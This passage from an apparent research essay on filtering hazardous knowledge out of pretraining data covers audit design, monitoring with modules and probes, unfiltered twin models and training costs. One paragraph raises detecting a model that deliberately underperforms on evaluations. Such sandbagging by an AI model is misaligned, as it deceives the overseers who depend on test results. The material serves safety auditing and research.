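All of these methods can miss a dangerous capability if the auditor decides what to test using the same definition of the hazard that the developer used to decide what to delete. Suppose there are 100 routes to the capability, each relying on a different combination of knowledge. The developer's definition covers 80 of them, and the filter blocks all 80. The auditor tests the same 80 and finds nothing, but a user could still reach the capability through any of the other 20.

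If a second auditor instead tests 50 routes chosen at random from the full 100, the expected number of open ones is

$$50\times\frac{20}{100}=10.$$

The chance of finding no open route is about one in 11 million. Even ten random routes would include at least one 90% of the time, but the first auditor tested eight times as many and had no chance of finding any.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of routes to choose from. But two lists that people have drawn up independently can give an estimate of the total, in the same way that ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the developer lists 80 routes, the auditor lists 50 and 40 are on both lists, the estimate is

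$$\frac{80\times50}{40}=100.$$

The estimate is too low if both lists come from the same textbooks. If they had 48 routes in common, it would fall to 83, and the developer would believe that the filter had missed only three.

O'Brien and colleagues' study is a real example of a shared definition. They used the papers behind the WMDP benchmark to build their blocklist, retrain their models and write their open-book questions, and WMDP itself was their main test. They acknowledge that deciding what a model should and shouldn't do is difficult, and say they simply used benchmark performance as their target.

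Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine has a similar problem, because they based it mostly on the topics in three of the exam benchmarks they used for testing. The definition excluded psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and childcare. Their questions about common health worries were a more independent test, because they came from web searches. Those questions revealed differences between the filters that the exams mostly didn't.

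Two definitions of the same harm can produce very different filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned named people. One list of offensive words removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of the relevant sentences, depending on the people's gender and origin. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, removed about 0.1%. They conclude that choosing a filter means focusing on some sources of harm and overlooking others. An auditor with a different definition will therefore probably check text that the developer never considered.

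Maiwald and colleagues reduced the problem by testing every model on five nested groups of viruses, from influenza A alone to all viruses, regardless of which ones they had filtered from its training data. This let them measure a model's ability both on the viruses its filter covered and on those it didn't.

### Can anyone watch what is left?

A company that hosts its own model can also look for hazardous use after release. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that filtering makes this harder, because any hazardous ability that survives is spread throughout the network, so nobody can see when the model uses it. If the knowledge is instead in a known module, the developer can gradually weaken that module and see how the model's answers change. The essay suggests that developers might even be able to expose a model that deliberately does badly on tests by weakening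 its knowledge of how they evaluate models and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Watching the module works for knowledge that the module holds. But proxies are a problem in the shared weights. In the models that Roland and colleagues trained, those weights kept about as much ability on the removed topics as a filtered model has. That ability is as spread out as it is in a filtered model, and watching the module would reveal nothing about it. Auditors also can't use this method on an open-weight model if the developer deletes the module before release.

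A filtered model may also be worse at recognising the material its developer removed, which would make it harder to control. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence of poorer recognition for toxicity. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text after removing documents above a chosen toxicity score. The mildest filter kept 98% of the text and the strictest kept 61%. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples of toxic language and tested how well it could identify new ones.

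The models trained on the most strictly filtered data produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. The models best at identifying it were trained on data put through a reverse filter, which removed the *least* toxic documents. The loss of recognition may be fairly small, however. When Longpre and colleagues removed all books, which contained a lot of toxic text, from another collection, toxic output fell by 6.2% and the ability to identify toxicity fell by 1.3%.

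Rathi and Radford got a different result for knowledge. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on examples that paired each health question with a one-sentence refusal and each ordinary instruction with a normal answer. They repeated the training with three random seeds, then tested the models on new requests and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals.

Token removal doubled the refusal rate on health questions, while models trained with loss masking refused them slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Only document filtering caused many refusals of ordinary requests. The pattern was similar when the models only had to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, though document filtering did somewhat better with the marker.

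Filtering doesn't necessarily make a model harder to control on the removed subject, because the model only has to recognise that the subject is unfamiliar. But a developer might have trouble getting a model to discuss one removed topic and refuse another, because the models with token filtering were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

Monitoring for misuse requires even finer distinctions, since a nurse and an attacker may ask about the same disease. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests in four families of models. Probes trained on a base model worked about as well on versions that developers later trained to reason or chat. But on one set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

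None of those models was filtered, and there seems to be no published test of whether probes for hazardous use still work on filtered language models. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that such a probe would detect the subject but might not reliably distinguish one use from another. A probe built for an unfiltered model also couldn't simply be reused on a filtered one trained from scratch, because the two models would represent information differently.

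Filtering could make monitoring easier in one respect. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without stored knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give a monitor more text to examine. This would help only when the company can see the reasoning, which it can't do when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer.

### An unfiltered twin

The best way to measure a filter's effect is to compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same design, size and amount of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did. If both models can exploit the same clues in a test, or are equally bad at following its format, those effects largely cancel out. Without this comparison, a low score might just mean that the model is weak.

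OpenAI's analysis of gpt-oss shows that looser comparisons are hard to interpret. OpenAI had reduced the amount of biology-related text in the model's pretraining data, and it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that does about equally well on general tests but didn't have the same reduction. This should have given o4-mini an advantage in biology, yet gpt-oss's biology scores were in line with its general ability. The filter may have missed too much, related text may have made up for the loss, or the tests may have mostly measured general reasoning. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

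Twins are expensive because they require a second training run. The number of operations needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is roughly $6ND$, so each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(5.5\times10^{11})\approx2.3\times10^{22}$$

operations. If a rented chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour, that comes to about $40,000. At the same price, a run with $10^{26}$ operations would cost about $170 million, and a twin would cost as much again.

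Training pairs of small models and extrapolating the trend to larger ones takes less computing. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a model a tenth of the size takes a hundredth of the computing, so a pair takes 2% of the computing of the full run. But small pairs can't show whether a much larger model would make inferences that the small ones can't.

The developer could also save money by letting the twins share the first part of their training. The shared part would have to use filtered text, because Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. One copy could then continue on filtered text while the other also received the deleted material. The second copy might still learn less from that material than a twin trained on it from the start. A model with removable modules is another way to approximate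 the twins, since switching a module on and off gives two versions from one training run.

Outside auditors can rarely make these comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution. Commercial developers publish much less. Stranisci and Hardmeier examined 55 technical reports on language models and found that some developers had once released their filters and data for others to study. C4, a well-known collection of web text, is available in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Stranisci and Hardmeier say developers now tend to disclose neither their filtering code nor its results.

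Casper and colleagues similarly complain that model cards, the documents that describe released models, often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing it used for filtering. Outsiders therefore can't work out why filtering succeeded in one model and failed in another. An auditor then has much the same problem as a regulator checking for gender discrimination by a lender that never recorded gender.

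### Audits that could expose proxies

An auditor who has only the finished model can still look for signs that its knowledge of the filtered subject came from proxies. Related text can reveal a general principle but not an arbitrary detail, such as the code to a safe. The auditor could therefore write one set of questions on facts that a good reasoner could infer and another on arbitrary details. If the model does well on the first set and no better than chance on the second, it probably learned the subject from related text. If it does well on both, the filter probably missed some of the text it was meant to remove.

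The people who write the questions shouldn't have seen the developer's blocklist or classifier. They should run the test without search tools, both with and without time to reason. Answers that appear only when the model reasons at length suggest that it worked out the fact during the test rather than learning it in training.

A developer could go further by training four small models instead of two. A twin shows how much ability the filter removed, but not where the remaining ability came from. To find that out, the developer would also need to train two models without the adjacent text, one with the hazardous text and one without it. The scores in the table are invented.

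| | Adjacent text kept | Adjacent text deleted | Value of adjacent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text kept | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Hazardous text deleted | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

In this example, adjacent text raises the test score by 16 points more once the hazardous text is gone, just as the slope on prescriptions rises when the insurer deletes its customers' ages. If adjacent text raised the score by less after the deletion, its main role would have been to help the model understand the hazardous text. The researchers would first have to search the adjacent text for direct statements of the hazardous facts, because removing any that the filter missed would produce the same drop in scores. They should also compare the models' losses, since adjacent text can't raise a test score much when the score is already near its maximum.

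Maiwald and colleagues trained three of these four models for viral proteins: one on everything, one without viruses, and one without viruses or their relatives. They didn't train the fourth, which would have kept the viruses and lost only the relatives. Their results therefore show that relatives help a model trained without viruses, but not whether they help it more than they would help a model trained with viruses. None of the text experiments with hazardous knowledge included all four models either.
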